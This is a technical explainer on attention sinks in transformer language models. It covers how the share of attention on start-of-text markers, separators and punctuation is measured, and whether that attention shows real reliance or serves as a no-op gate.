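# Whether attention weights on uninformative tokens indicate what a neural model relies on

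## Attention weights, default tokens and what it means to rely on an input

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, uses attention to move information from one part of its input to another. For each part of the input, the network computes non-negative numbers called attention weights, which determine how much of every other part goes into the next step of the computation. People often read these weights as a record of what the model used, because they are easy to extract and draw. In many transformers, however, a large share of the weight, often more than half, goes to tokens with no evident bearing on the task, such as a start-of-text marker, a separator or a comma. It is hard to tell from the weights alone whether the model relies on those tokens, partly because a weight is only one factor in the computation and partly because "relies" can mean several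 things.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special symbols. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines vectors from different positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and 16,128 heads in total, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025).

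Each position has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Heads and feed-forward networks never overwrite this vector. They add their outputs to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The heads within a layer also add their outputs independently of one another. (The usual description, in which a layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, is algebraically the same thing.)

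A head whose output is close to zero therefore leaves the residual stream almost unchanged, so a head can in effect do nothing. Also, by the middle of the network, the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there. By layer 8, the vector at a comma's position may hold information from the rest of the sentence, and a head that attends to the comma in that layer receives something computed from that vector rather than from the punctuation mark alone.

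### The attention formula

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are what the head passes on. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced along with the transformer itself, the output of a head at position $i$ is

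$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ gives a score, which is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A final learned matrix maps the weighted sum of value vectors back to the size of the residual stream.

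Suppose a text has three tokens: a start-of-text marker, "Birds" and "sing". For the query at "sing", a head computes the (already divided) scores 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 23.8, so the weights are 0.844 on the marker, 0.114 on "Birds" and 0.042 on "sing". Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.844 therefore shows that the marker scored higher than the other tokens, but not whether it was a good match in any absolute sense. Because the weights must sum to 1, they also cannot all be small, even if none of the three tokens is useful to this head.

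If the value vectors are (0.1, 0) for the marker, (2, 1) for "Birds" and (0, 1) for "sing", the head's output is about (0.31, 0.16). The marker has 84% of the weight but contributes only 0.08 of the 0.31 in the first entry, while "Birds" has 11% of the weight and contributes 0.23. An attention map shows only the weights. Elhage and colleagues explain that the weights determine which positions a head moves information from, while the value computation separately determines what information it moves.

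### Causal and bidirectional attention

GPT-2 and most current language models use causal attention, in which the head at a given position gives weight only to that position and earlier ones. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The model can then be trained to predict every next token without having access to the answer.

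Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a Google model, to recover words rather than continue a text. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. Its attention is bidirectional, so every position can attend to every other.

In a causal model, the first position can attend only to itself, so later text cannot affect its vector in any layer. If the first token is always the same marker, that vector is the same for every text, and what a given head receives from it is constant. In BERT, heads at a separator's position can gather information from the whole input, but whether they do is an empirical question.

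### The special tokens

Developers add special tokens to the input for practical reasons. To train a language model, they join many documents and cut the result into sequences of fixed length. The start-of-text marker, usually written BOS for "beginning of sequence", shows where a new document begins. If they cut the text after adding the markers, a sequence may not start with one. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that this put a mostly random token in the first position during Llama-2's training.

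BERT's input always starts with [CLS], short for "classification". When someone adapts BERT to sort texts into categories, the classifier uses the final vector at [CLS] as a summary of the input. Attention *from* [CLS] is therefore important in the last layer, which is separate from how much other tokens attend *to* [CLS]. The token [SEP] separates two texts that BERT processes together, such as a question and a passage, and another [SEP] closes the input.

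These markers tend to receive attention largely regardless of what the text is about, and so do common punctuation and the first token of a text, whatever it is. "Default tokens" is a convenient name for them, but the research literature more often calls them attention sinks, and definitions of that term differ. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, includes low information content in its definition, under which a sink must draw far more attention than its meaning warrants. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink only as a position that attracts disproportionate attention across many queries, with no assumption about why. This neutral definition is better here because whether a sink contributes anything is the question at issue.

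### Reading weights as importance

There are some good reasons to read attention weights as importance. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, call attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested interpretability as a side benefit of the Transformer architecture, and showed attention heads whose patterns seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. The weights are also convenient because the model computes them anyway, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists direct access and low computational demands as the attractions of the method.

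The problem starts with an assumption that usually goes unstated. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a post-mortem on attempts to find meaning in transformer internals, describes it as the assumption that if a model assigns high attention from one token to another, the second token meaningfully influences the representation or the prediction at the first. Influencing a representation is different from influencing a prediction. The clear meaning that Clark and colleagues give attention weights holds for one head in one layer, but the prediction also depends on the value vector, the other heads and every later layer. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains predictions, yet Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, still describe analysing the weights as a standard approach to interpreting language models.

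Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and their example of the harm is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They treat an attention map as a testable claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. They also think faithfulness should be judged by degree, because any explanation simplifies and so a counterexample can always be found.

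The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for default tokens, which can receive most of a model's attention. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token, and Barbero and colleagues report almost 80% on the start-of-text marker for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. Such a map looks wrong to a human reader, which makes it implausible but not necessarily unfaithful. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest makes the map look much more sensible, but does not guarantee that it matches the computation better. Researchers also have not settled what the weight on the first token is for. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a review of work on first-token attention, cites both the view that it serves as an implicit no-op (a way for a head to add almost nothing) and a recent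 argument that it encodes global information that shapes the output.

### Three senses of reliance

A model relies on an input if changing that input, or what the attention heads receive from it, changes the model's prediction. For a token that receives a lot of attention, such changes could reveal three different kinds of dependence.

A prediction may depend on a token's **content**, meaning which token it is. In "The capital of France is", for example, replacing "France" with "Italy" should change the answer. Most people have this kind of dependence in mind when they look at an attention map. The natural test is to put a different token in the same position and see whether the prediction changes. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) blanked the first token's embedding but kept its positional signal, and the average attention weight on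 that position stayed at 0.56. The token's identity evidently did not draw the attention, but the weight alone cannot show what the prediction depended on.

A model may rely on the **presence** of a token at a position without relying much on which token it is. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book while keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four tokens, so which tokens filled those positions made little difference.

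A model can need a particular token to be present even when that token never varies and so carries no information about the text. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start-of-text marker always in first place. When they removed the marker, so that an ordinary token came first, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

**Placement.** The model may rely on this token receiving weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. In the three-token example, setting the marker's value vector to zero changes the head's output only from (0.31, 0.16) to (0.23, 0.16). Removing the marker shifts its weight to the other two tokens, giving "Birds" 0.731 and "sing" 0.269, and the output becomes (1.46, 1.00), about five times as long as the original. The marker was therefore keeping the output small mainly by taking weight from the other tokens, and its own value vector had little effect.

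Deleting a token tests presence and placement together, so Xiao and colleagues' result does not separate them. They attribute the result to placement, because removing the first tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator and shifts the remaining weights. But the perplexities would look much the same if later positions needed some constant vector from the start of the text. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the value vector and the weight separately, as Fesser and colleagues did in image transformers. For one group of sinks, zeroing the value vector made little difference and blocking attention to the sink was far more disruptive, which points to placement. For another group, zeroing the value vector was disruptive, but replacing it with the sink's value vector from a different image did much less damage. In that group, the model needed a vector from the sink,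 but a nearly generic one was enough, so it relied on the sink's presence and little on its content. Fesser and colleagues measured changes in the network's final-layer representations, not in its predictions.

Placement is also the sense of reliance that an attention map is least able to show. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating such a map as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. A token that matters through placement makes no independent contribution, because it only affects how much weight the other tokens get.

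## How the share of attention on default tokens is measured

The default share is the fraction of attention in a head, layer or whole model that goes to default tokens. Some researchers average the attention weights, while others count the heads whose weight on a token exceeds a threshold, and the choice can change the result substantially. For the first token in Llama 3 8B and its close successor Llama 3.1 8B, three calculations have given 99%, 71% and 46%.

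### Averaging the weights

The most direct method is to add up the weight on a class of tokens and divide by the total weight. Vig and Belinkov wrote a formula for this to find out which parts of speech each head attends to, but it works for any class of tokens $C$. For one head and a corpus $X$ of texts, the proportion is

$$P(C) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x_j \in C]}{\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

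where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, and $\mathbb{1}[x_j \in C]$ is 1 if the token at position $j$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The weights for each query sum to one, so the denominator equals the number of tokens in the corpus. $P(C)$ is therefore an average over queries, and a long text affects it more than a short one.

Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, averaging 27.7 tokens each. GPT-2 does not use a start-of-text marker, so the first token was whatever the sentence began with. That token received 57% of attention on average, but the share varied greatly between heads. Some heads put over 97% of their attention on it, while heads in the initial layers put little there.

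Part of that 57% is automatic, because causal attention leaves early positions few tokens to choose from. If a head spread its attention evenly over everything it could see, the query at position $i$ would give the first token a weight of $1/i$. The average over a text of $T$ tokens would then be

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

which is the reference value that Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, use for first-token attention. For a sentence of 28 tokens it comes to 14%, so GPT-2's first token received about four times as much attention as it would have under an even spread.

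Clark and colleagues measured BERT in a similar way. They took 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens and calculated the average weight that each head puts on each type of token. For one segment of $n$ tokens this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in C}\alpha_{ij}$$

Because BERT's attention is bidirectional, an even spread would give each class of token a share of attention equal to its share of the tokens. [SEP] occurs twice per segment, and most segments have 128 tokens, so its expected share is about 1/64, or 1.6%. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] actually received over half of the attention, more than 30 times its expected share. This is a far larger multiple than GPT-2's 57% represents, although BERT's longer texts account for some of the difference. Early heads often attend to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and deep heads to periods and commas, so a figure for [SEP] alone would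 understate BERT's default share in its early and late layers.

The result also depends on how repeated tokens are counted. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) also added up the weight a token receives and divided by the length of the input, but when an input had several tokens of the same type, they kept only the largest value instead of adding the values together. [SEP] then scored higher on a sentiment task than on their other tasks, which they attribute to the sentiment task having one sentence and so one [SEP], while the others have two. If two separators each receive 30% of the attention, keeping the largest value gives 30%, while Clark and colleagues' method gives 60%.

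These averages treat every query alike, which can hide large differences. Clark and colleagues found that when the query was [SEP] itself, over 90% of the attention went to the two [SEP] tokens, which is one of their reasons for suspecting that this attention is a no-op. *LayerCake* (2025) instead measures attention from a single query, the first token of the model's answer. In Llama 2 7B, on a set of questions that tests truthfulness, punctuation received the largest share in layers 0 to 4, and content words gained attention in the middle layers. This measure is more relevant to what a particular answer drew on than an average over the whole text.

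Later models also have large default shares. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium (350 million parameters) on a standard collection of web text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report 63% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, on educational web pages. However, the models described in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. These models multiply the output of attention by a learned gate, which can scale it down to almost nothing.

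### The effect of text length

Tao and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured attention to the first token in eleven kinds of text, at five lengths. The table shows their averages for standard attention, next to the value the first token would receive if attention were spread evenly.

| Length in tokens | Share on first token | Even spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
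| 32 | 22.53% | 12.68% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 14.84% | 7.41% | 2.0 |
| 128 | 9.59% | 4.24% | 2.3 |
| 256 | 6.12% | 2.39% | 2.6 |
| 512 | 3.85% | 1.33% | 2.9 |

As the text grows, the first token's share of attention falls to about a sixth of its initial value, while its ratio to an even share rises. Both columns are correct, but a share is hard to interpret without the text length, and comparing the 57% for GPT-2 with a figure from much longer texts would be misleading.

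All of these shares are also far below the 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Short training may partly explain this. Tao and colleagues trained on only 20 billion tokens, and Kaul and colleagues found that the first token's dominance was stronger in models trained for longer.

Sequence length can reverse a comparison between models. Tao and colleagues also trained a version with QK-Norm, a technique in OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 that rescales queries and keys to limit the size of the attention scores. This version put less attention on the first token than the standard version at 32 tokens (21.11% against 22.53%), but more at 512 tokens (4.21% against 3.85%).

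Text length also makes it difficult to compare kinds of text. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil examined GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five categories of text and found the strongest attention to the first token in short texts and the weakest in code. Tao and colleagues held the length at 512 tokens and found that, of eleven text types, code had the highest share in the standard model, at 4.97%. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the type of text made a negligible difference. They also recommend comparing models at a fixed length. Khalil's result for short texts is expected from the arithmetic. Length may also partly explain the result for code, although the studies used different models as well.

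Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) correct for position directly in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They define a token's "marginal attention" as the average weight it receives from all queries, multiplied by the length of the vector that the head would add from that token. They sum this over heads, rank the tokens, and remove the average effect of a token's relative position in the document. Across 67 models, the resulting profile had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and 0.02 with the consensus on a different one. Deleting punctuation and whitespace raised the agreement slightly, so delimiters do not explain it. However, ranking the tokens and correcting for position both limit the influence of one extreme token at the start, so the 0.87 mostly reflects how models distribute the rest of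 their attention. The share on default tokens could still be large or small.

### Counting heads

Researchers look at each head separately because an average across heads does not show whether a few heads put nearly all their attention on a default token or many heads put a moderate amount there.

Kovaleva and colleagues classified attention maps by shape. They used versions of BERT fine-tuned on particular language tasks and labelled about 400 maps by hand. Of these, 30% were "vertical", meaning that queries throughout the input attended to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP]. They then trained a neural network on the labels and used it to classify maps from up to 1,000 examples per task. From the results, they estimated that at most 32% of heads in a paraphrase task and at most 61% in a duplicate-question task had patterns that varied with the input in a way that might reflect linguistic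 structure.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites the study as showing that fewer than half of the heads had such variable patterns, but at least half did on the duplicate-question task. Only some of the other heads focused on special tokens. Others attended to the previous or next token, mixed that with attention to special tokens, or attended within one of two sentences. Only the 30% figure isolates the vertical pattern, and it is a proportion of maps in a hand-labelled sample, so it doesn't measure how much weight the special tokens received in each map.

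Gu and colleagues replaced the visual categories with a threshold. For a head $h$ in layer $l$, they first average the weight on position $k$ over all queries that can attend to it:

$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}^{l,h}$$

The sink metric is then the fraction of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads,

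$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\bar{\alpha}_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

The paper mostly uses $k = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. On natural text, the metric was 77.00% for GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2 model), 92.47% for Llama 2 7B and 99.02% for Llama 3 8B.

Two models can have the same default share but different sink metrics. Suppose one model has two heads, with average weights of 0.97 and 0.17 on the first token, and another has two heads that both average 0.57. The default share is 57% in both models. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the sink metric is 50% for the uneven model and 100% for the even one. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, it is still 50% for the uneven model but 0% for the even one. A reader who saw only the sink metric could conclude that either model attends to its first token more than the other, depending on $\epsilon$.

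Barbero and colleagues report that almost 80% of attention in Llama 405B goes to the start-of-text marker, but the result they cite is a sink metric of 78.29% with $\epsilon = 0.8$. This metric is the proportion of heads whose average attention weight on the marker is above 0.8. If the average weight is between 0.8 and 1 in those heads and between 0 and 0.8 in the rest, the share of attention could be anywhere from 63% to 96%, so the metric does not establish that it is almost 80%.

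Applying the same calculation to Barbero and colleagues' 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B gives a range of 37% to 89%, which includes Cunningham and Muça Cirone's average of 71%. The 46% and the 99% for the two 8B models are also compatible, because Barbero and colleagues set a much higher threshold for the weight in each head than Gu and colleagues did. At a threshold of 0.8, the metric rises from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Because the threshold is the same for all three models, comparing them gives better evidence that sinks grow with model size than any one of the figures gives of how much attention sinks receive.

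Kaul and colleagues instead counted how often the first token has the highest weight. In GPT-2 Medium it did in 76% of query-head combinations, although it received 52% of the attention. The two numbers can differ widely, because a weight of 0.2 is the highest if every other token has less. In a small GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained only briefly, the first token had the highest weight in 33% of combinations but received 17% of the attention. For Llama models they report that it had the highest weight up to 98% of the time, which is not its share of the attention.

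### Choosing a threshold

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best threshold $\epsilon$. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but not too sensitive to text length. The metric tends to fall as texts get longer, and it falls faster when the threshold is higher.

The choice of threshold $\epsilon$ matters much more for some models than for others. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested five models on 64-token Wikipedia texts without a start-of-text marker. In Llama 2 7B, the metric fell only from 93% to 88% as they raised $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.5. In Mistral 7B, it was 22.6% at 0.2, 3.4% at 0.3 and 0.3% at 0.4, so whether that model counts as having a sink depends on the threshold.

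With the marker in place, the same Mistral model scored 98.3% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Including a marker in the test text can thus affect the score more than the threshold does, and a figure for Mistral is hard to interpret without knowing whether one was included. Llama 2 7B scored about 93% either way. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a training difference that may be relevant: Llama's attention covers the whole context, so the marker stays visible, while Mistral's covers a sliding window of recent tokens, from which the marker eventually drops out.

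If the threshold is too low for a text's length, the sink metric can be high even when attention is spread evenly. Llama and Mistral models have little basis for preferring the first token in a text that repeats a single token, and Gu and colleagues found a sink metric of 0% for them on 64 such tokens. Kiya and colleagues shortened the text to 16 tokens and lowered $\epsilon$ to 0.2, and the metric for Llama 2 7B rose to 96%. Over 16 tokens, evenly spread attention gives the first position an average weight of 0.211, which is already above that threshold. When they raised $\epsilon$ to 0.3, the metric fell back to almost zero. Kiya and colleagues conclude that the field needs metrics that take length into account.

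The survey by Su and colleagues gives a criterion that does depend on length, but in an awkward way. It identifies individual tokens as sinks instead of counting heads. In a text of $L$ tokens, the token at position $j$ is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij} > \tau\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ik}$$

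Each of the $L$ queries distributes a total weight of 1, so the weights sum to $L$ and the average total per token, $\mu$, is always 1. The criterion therefore reduces to whether a token receives a total of more than $\tau$. The survey's example value for $\tau$, from an earlier study, is 1,000. With that value, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink, even if every query puts its entire weight on the first token. This excludes all of Vig and Belinkov's sentences and Gu and colleagues' 64-token texts. To count as a sink, a token must receive an average weight above 0.5 in a text of 2,000 tokens, but only above 0.1 in a text of 10,000. The criterion is therefore easier to meet in longer texts, and $\tau$ would have to increase with length to keep the standard constant.

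### Dropping the first token and renormalising

Researchers often exclude default tokens so they can study the remaining attention. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token as uninformative because other tokens appeared to attend to it by default when nothing else was relevant. They called this "null attention". *A Primer in BERTology* reports that many researchers studying BERT likewise analyze only attention between words. It warns that their conclusions are not warranted if attention to special tokens matters for the model's predictions.

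Excluding default tokens leaves weights that no longer sum to one. Dividing each by their new total renormalises them but can magnify tiny weights. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to a noun and 0.01 to a verb. If the first token is excluded, the noun's renormalised weight is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, and the head now seems to focus strongly on the noun.

Renormalising also changes which computation the map describes. Because of how softmax works, the new weights are exactly those the head would have produced if it could not attend to the first token. Such a head may behave quite differently from the one in the model. In the earlier example with "Birds" and "sing", removing the start-of-text marker made the head's output vector about five times as long.

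Vig and Belinkov avoided most of this problem by adding up the remaining weights over the whole corpus before dividing. If a second query gives 0.10 to the first token, 0.18 to a noun and 0.72 to a verb, renormalising each query separately puts the noun at 80% for the first query and 20% for the second, an average of 50%. Adding up first gives (0.04 + 0.18)/(0.05 + 0.90), or 23%, because the first query contributes only 0.05 of the 0.95 total.

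The result is still a share of the attention left after filtering. Vig and Belinkov found that nouns received 43% of this remaining attention from one head in layer 9, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. If a head with this preference put 90% of its weight on the first token, nouns would receive only about 4% of its total attention. The filtering also affects their figures for where attention comes from, since a word type can gain a larger share just by having queries that put less weight on the first token.

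One of Vig and Belinkov's measures, entropy, did require weights that sum to one. Entropy is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is widely dispersed. To calculate it, they renormalised each query's remaining weights separately, but left out queries with over 90% of their attention on the first token so that the small remainder would not have a disproportionate influence. This rule would have excluded the query with weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The cutoff limits the magnification but does not eliminate it, because a query with exactly 90% on the first token stays in and its other weights become ten times as large.

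Picking only the top word has a similar weakness. To test whether heads track grammar, Clark and colleagues took the word each head attends to most, ignoring [SEP] and [CLS]. If a query has 95% of its weight on [SEP], this method selects a word from the remaining 5%. They report that ignoring the two tokens did not significantly change the accuracy for most heads. Other studies could easily repeat this check.

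## Why heads put weight on tokens they do not need

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to attend to. If that weight went to ordinary words, the head would add an unneeded mixture of their value vectors to the residual stream. The head can instead put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero and add almost nothing, so on this explanation attention to default tokens is a no-op.

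### The implicit gate

The argument can be made exact for a single query. Give the default token the index 0, and write $s_j$ for the score of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ for its weight and $v_j$ for its value vector. Separating the default token from the rest of the sum gives

$$o = \alpha_0 v_0 + \sum_{j \neq 0} \alpha_j v_j = \alpha_0 v_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,\bar{o}, \qquad \bar{o} = \sum_{j \neq 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_0}\, v_j$$

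Here $\bar{o}$ is the renormalised average over the other tokens, which is what the head would output if it could not attend to the default token. This identity holds for any $v_0$. If $v_0$ is close to zero, as it is in many heads that favour the first token, the first term is negligible and $o \approx (1-\alpha_0)\,\bar{o}$. The other tokens then determine what the head adds, and a larger default share $\alpha_0$ makes that contribution smaller.

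Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call the factor $1-\alpha_0$ an implicit gate. From the softmax formula, they show that

$$1-\alpha_0 = \frac{\sum_{j \neq 0} e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \neq 0} e^{s_j}} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \neq 0} e^{s_j} - s_0\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logarithm is a combined score for all the other tokens, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the marker scores 3, "Birds" 1 and "sing" 0. The combined score of the two words is 1.31, so the gate is $\sigma(-1.69)$, or 0.156, and the head adds 16% of what it would have added without the marker. If "Birds" scored 6 instead, the gate would rise to 0.95. One good match is enough to open the gate, so a head needs no separate mechanism to control when it acts.

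The combined score also grows with the length of the text. If each of $n$ other tokens scores 0, the combined score is $\log n$. In that case, the default token needs a score of about 6.4 to keep 90% of the weight against 64 other tokens, and about 10.5 against 4,096. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that first-token attention fell as texts got longer.

The approximation $v_0 \approx 0$ does not hold in every head. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3-8B and measured the model's average score on nine benchmarks. Zeroing it only in heads with an average weight above 0.75 on the first token barely changed the score (70.36 before, 70.38 after). Zeroing it in all heads lowered the score to 64.10, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 75 to 50. Fu and colleagues describe the loss from zeroing all heads as negligible, which is hard to reconcile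 with those numbers, although the larger Qwen3-14B lost only one point. The gate describes heads with a strong sink well, but in some other heads the first token's value vector evidently contributes to performance.

### The evidence from BERT

Clark and colleagues speculated in 2019 that attention to BERT's [SEP] token serves as a no-op, and then tested the idea. The alternative was that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other heads to read. If so, heads processing [SEP] should attend broadly across the segment, but more than 90% of their attention goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

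Further evidence comes from heads with a recognisable function. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The head identifies the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Words that are not nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. This is what one would expect if [SEP] receives the weight whenever the head's function does not apply. However, this is a qualitative observation about selected heads, and it is weak evidence about heads whose function nobody has identified.

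Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and the gradients for that attention become very small from the same layer onward. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

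The gradient actually supports something narrower. A head's output is a weighted sum, so the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to one weight is

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient $g_{ij}$ is small if $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that does not affect the loss. But a head's weights must sum to one, so it cannot change one weight alone. Moving a small amount of weight $\delta$ from [SEP] to a word $j$ changes the loss by roughly $\delta\,(g_{ij} - g_{i,\text{SEP}})$, which can be large even when the gradient for [SEP] is zero. The test is therefore good evidence that the vector from [SEP] matters little, but it does not show whether BERT relies on [SEP] to keep weight off the other tokens. The no-op explanation implies that it does.

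### Which token gets the weight

A no-op needs a token that is always available, and the usual default tokens meet this requirement. Clark and colleagues note that [SEP] and [CLS] are in every input and that BERT's training never hides them, while periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". They found a similar pattern in a separately trained version of BERT that ignores capital letters, so the preference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In a causal model, the first position is the only one that every query can attend to.

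Gu and colleagues changed the training data of small language models to see whether the sink would move. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, that token became the sink instead of the first one. When they replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink stayed in the first position, and the share of heads with a sink there rose from 18% to 27%. A random token carries no information about the rest of the text, so these models cannot have learned to attend to the first position because of the token's meaning.

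When the first two positions both held random tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second. The first position was still visible to every query, so visibility does not explain the move. Which token becomes the default seems to depend on details of the training data that nobody has fully worked out.

### Active and dormant heads

If attention to a default token switches a head off, the same head should switch on for suitable inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active for a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes very little. They studied this in a toy task whose sequences start with a marker and use an alphabet of 64 characters. Most characters depend only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. However, a "t", an "e" or a space is always followed by a copy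 of the character before it.

A transformer with one layer and one head learned to use its feed-forward network for ordinary characters, which require no information from other positions, and its head for copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous position, and everywhere else it attended to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence.

Guo and colleagues also explain how training produces this arrangement. Once the head puts some weight on the marker, what the marker's value vector adds is unwanted at most positions, so training shrinks the vector. A smaller vector makes the marker a better place for unneeded weight, so the weight grows further. This cycle, which they call mutual reinforcement, ends in a stable phase in which nearly all queries give the marker the same score. They also found the shrinking value vector and the near-identical scores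 during the training of OLMo 7B, an open language model, but their evidence there was inconclusive on how fast the marker's advantage over other tokens grows.

If $s_0$ is about the same for every query, the gate depends almost entirely on the combined score of the other tokens. The head then stays off until something in the text matches the query well enough to raise that score above a fixed threshold.

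Researchers have found heads like this in full-sized models. Guo and colleagues describe one in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. In this head, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

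Some heads are probably inactive because of how the model was trained, and not because the text gives them nothing to do. Using the average of $1-\alpha_0$ as a measure of activity, Fu and colleagues found that a small set of heads accounted for most of the activity in each model they examined, while many others showed very little. In a two-billion-parameter model that they trained, the most active heads were largely the same from one dataset to another. When they added a training penalty for uneven use of heads, activity became more even across heads and varied more between datasets, and the average score on ten benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 46.8.

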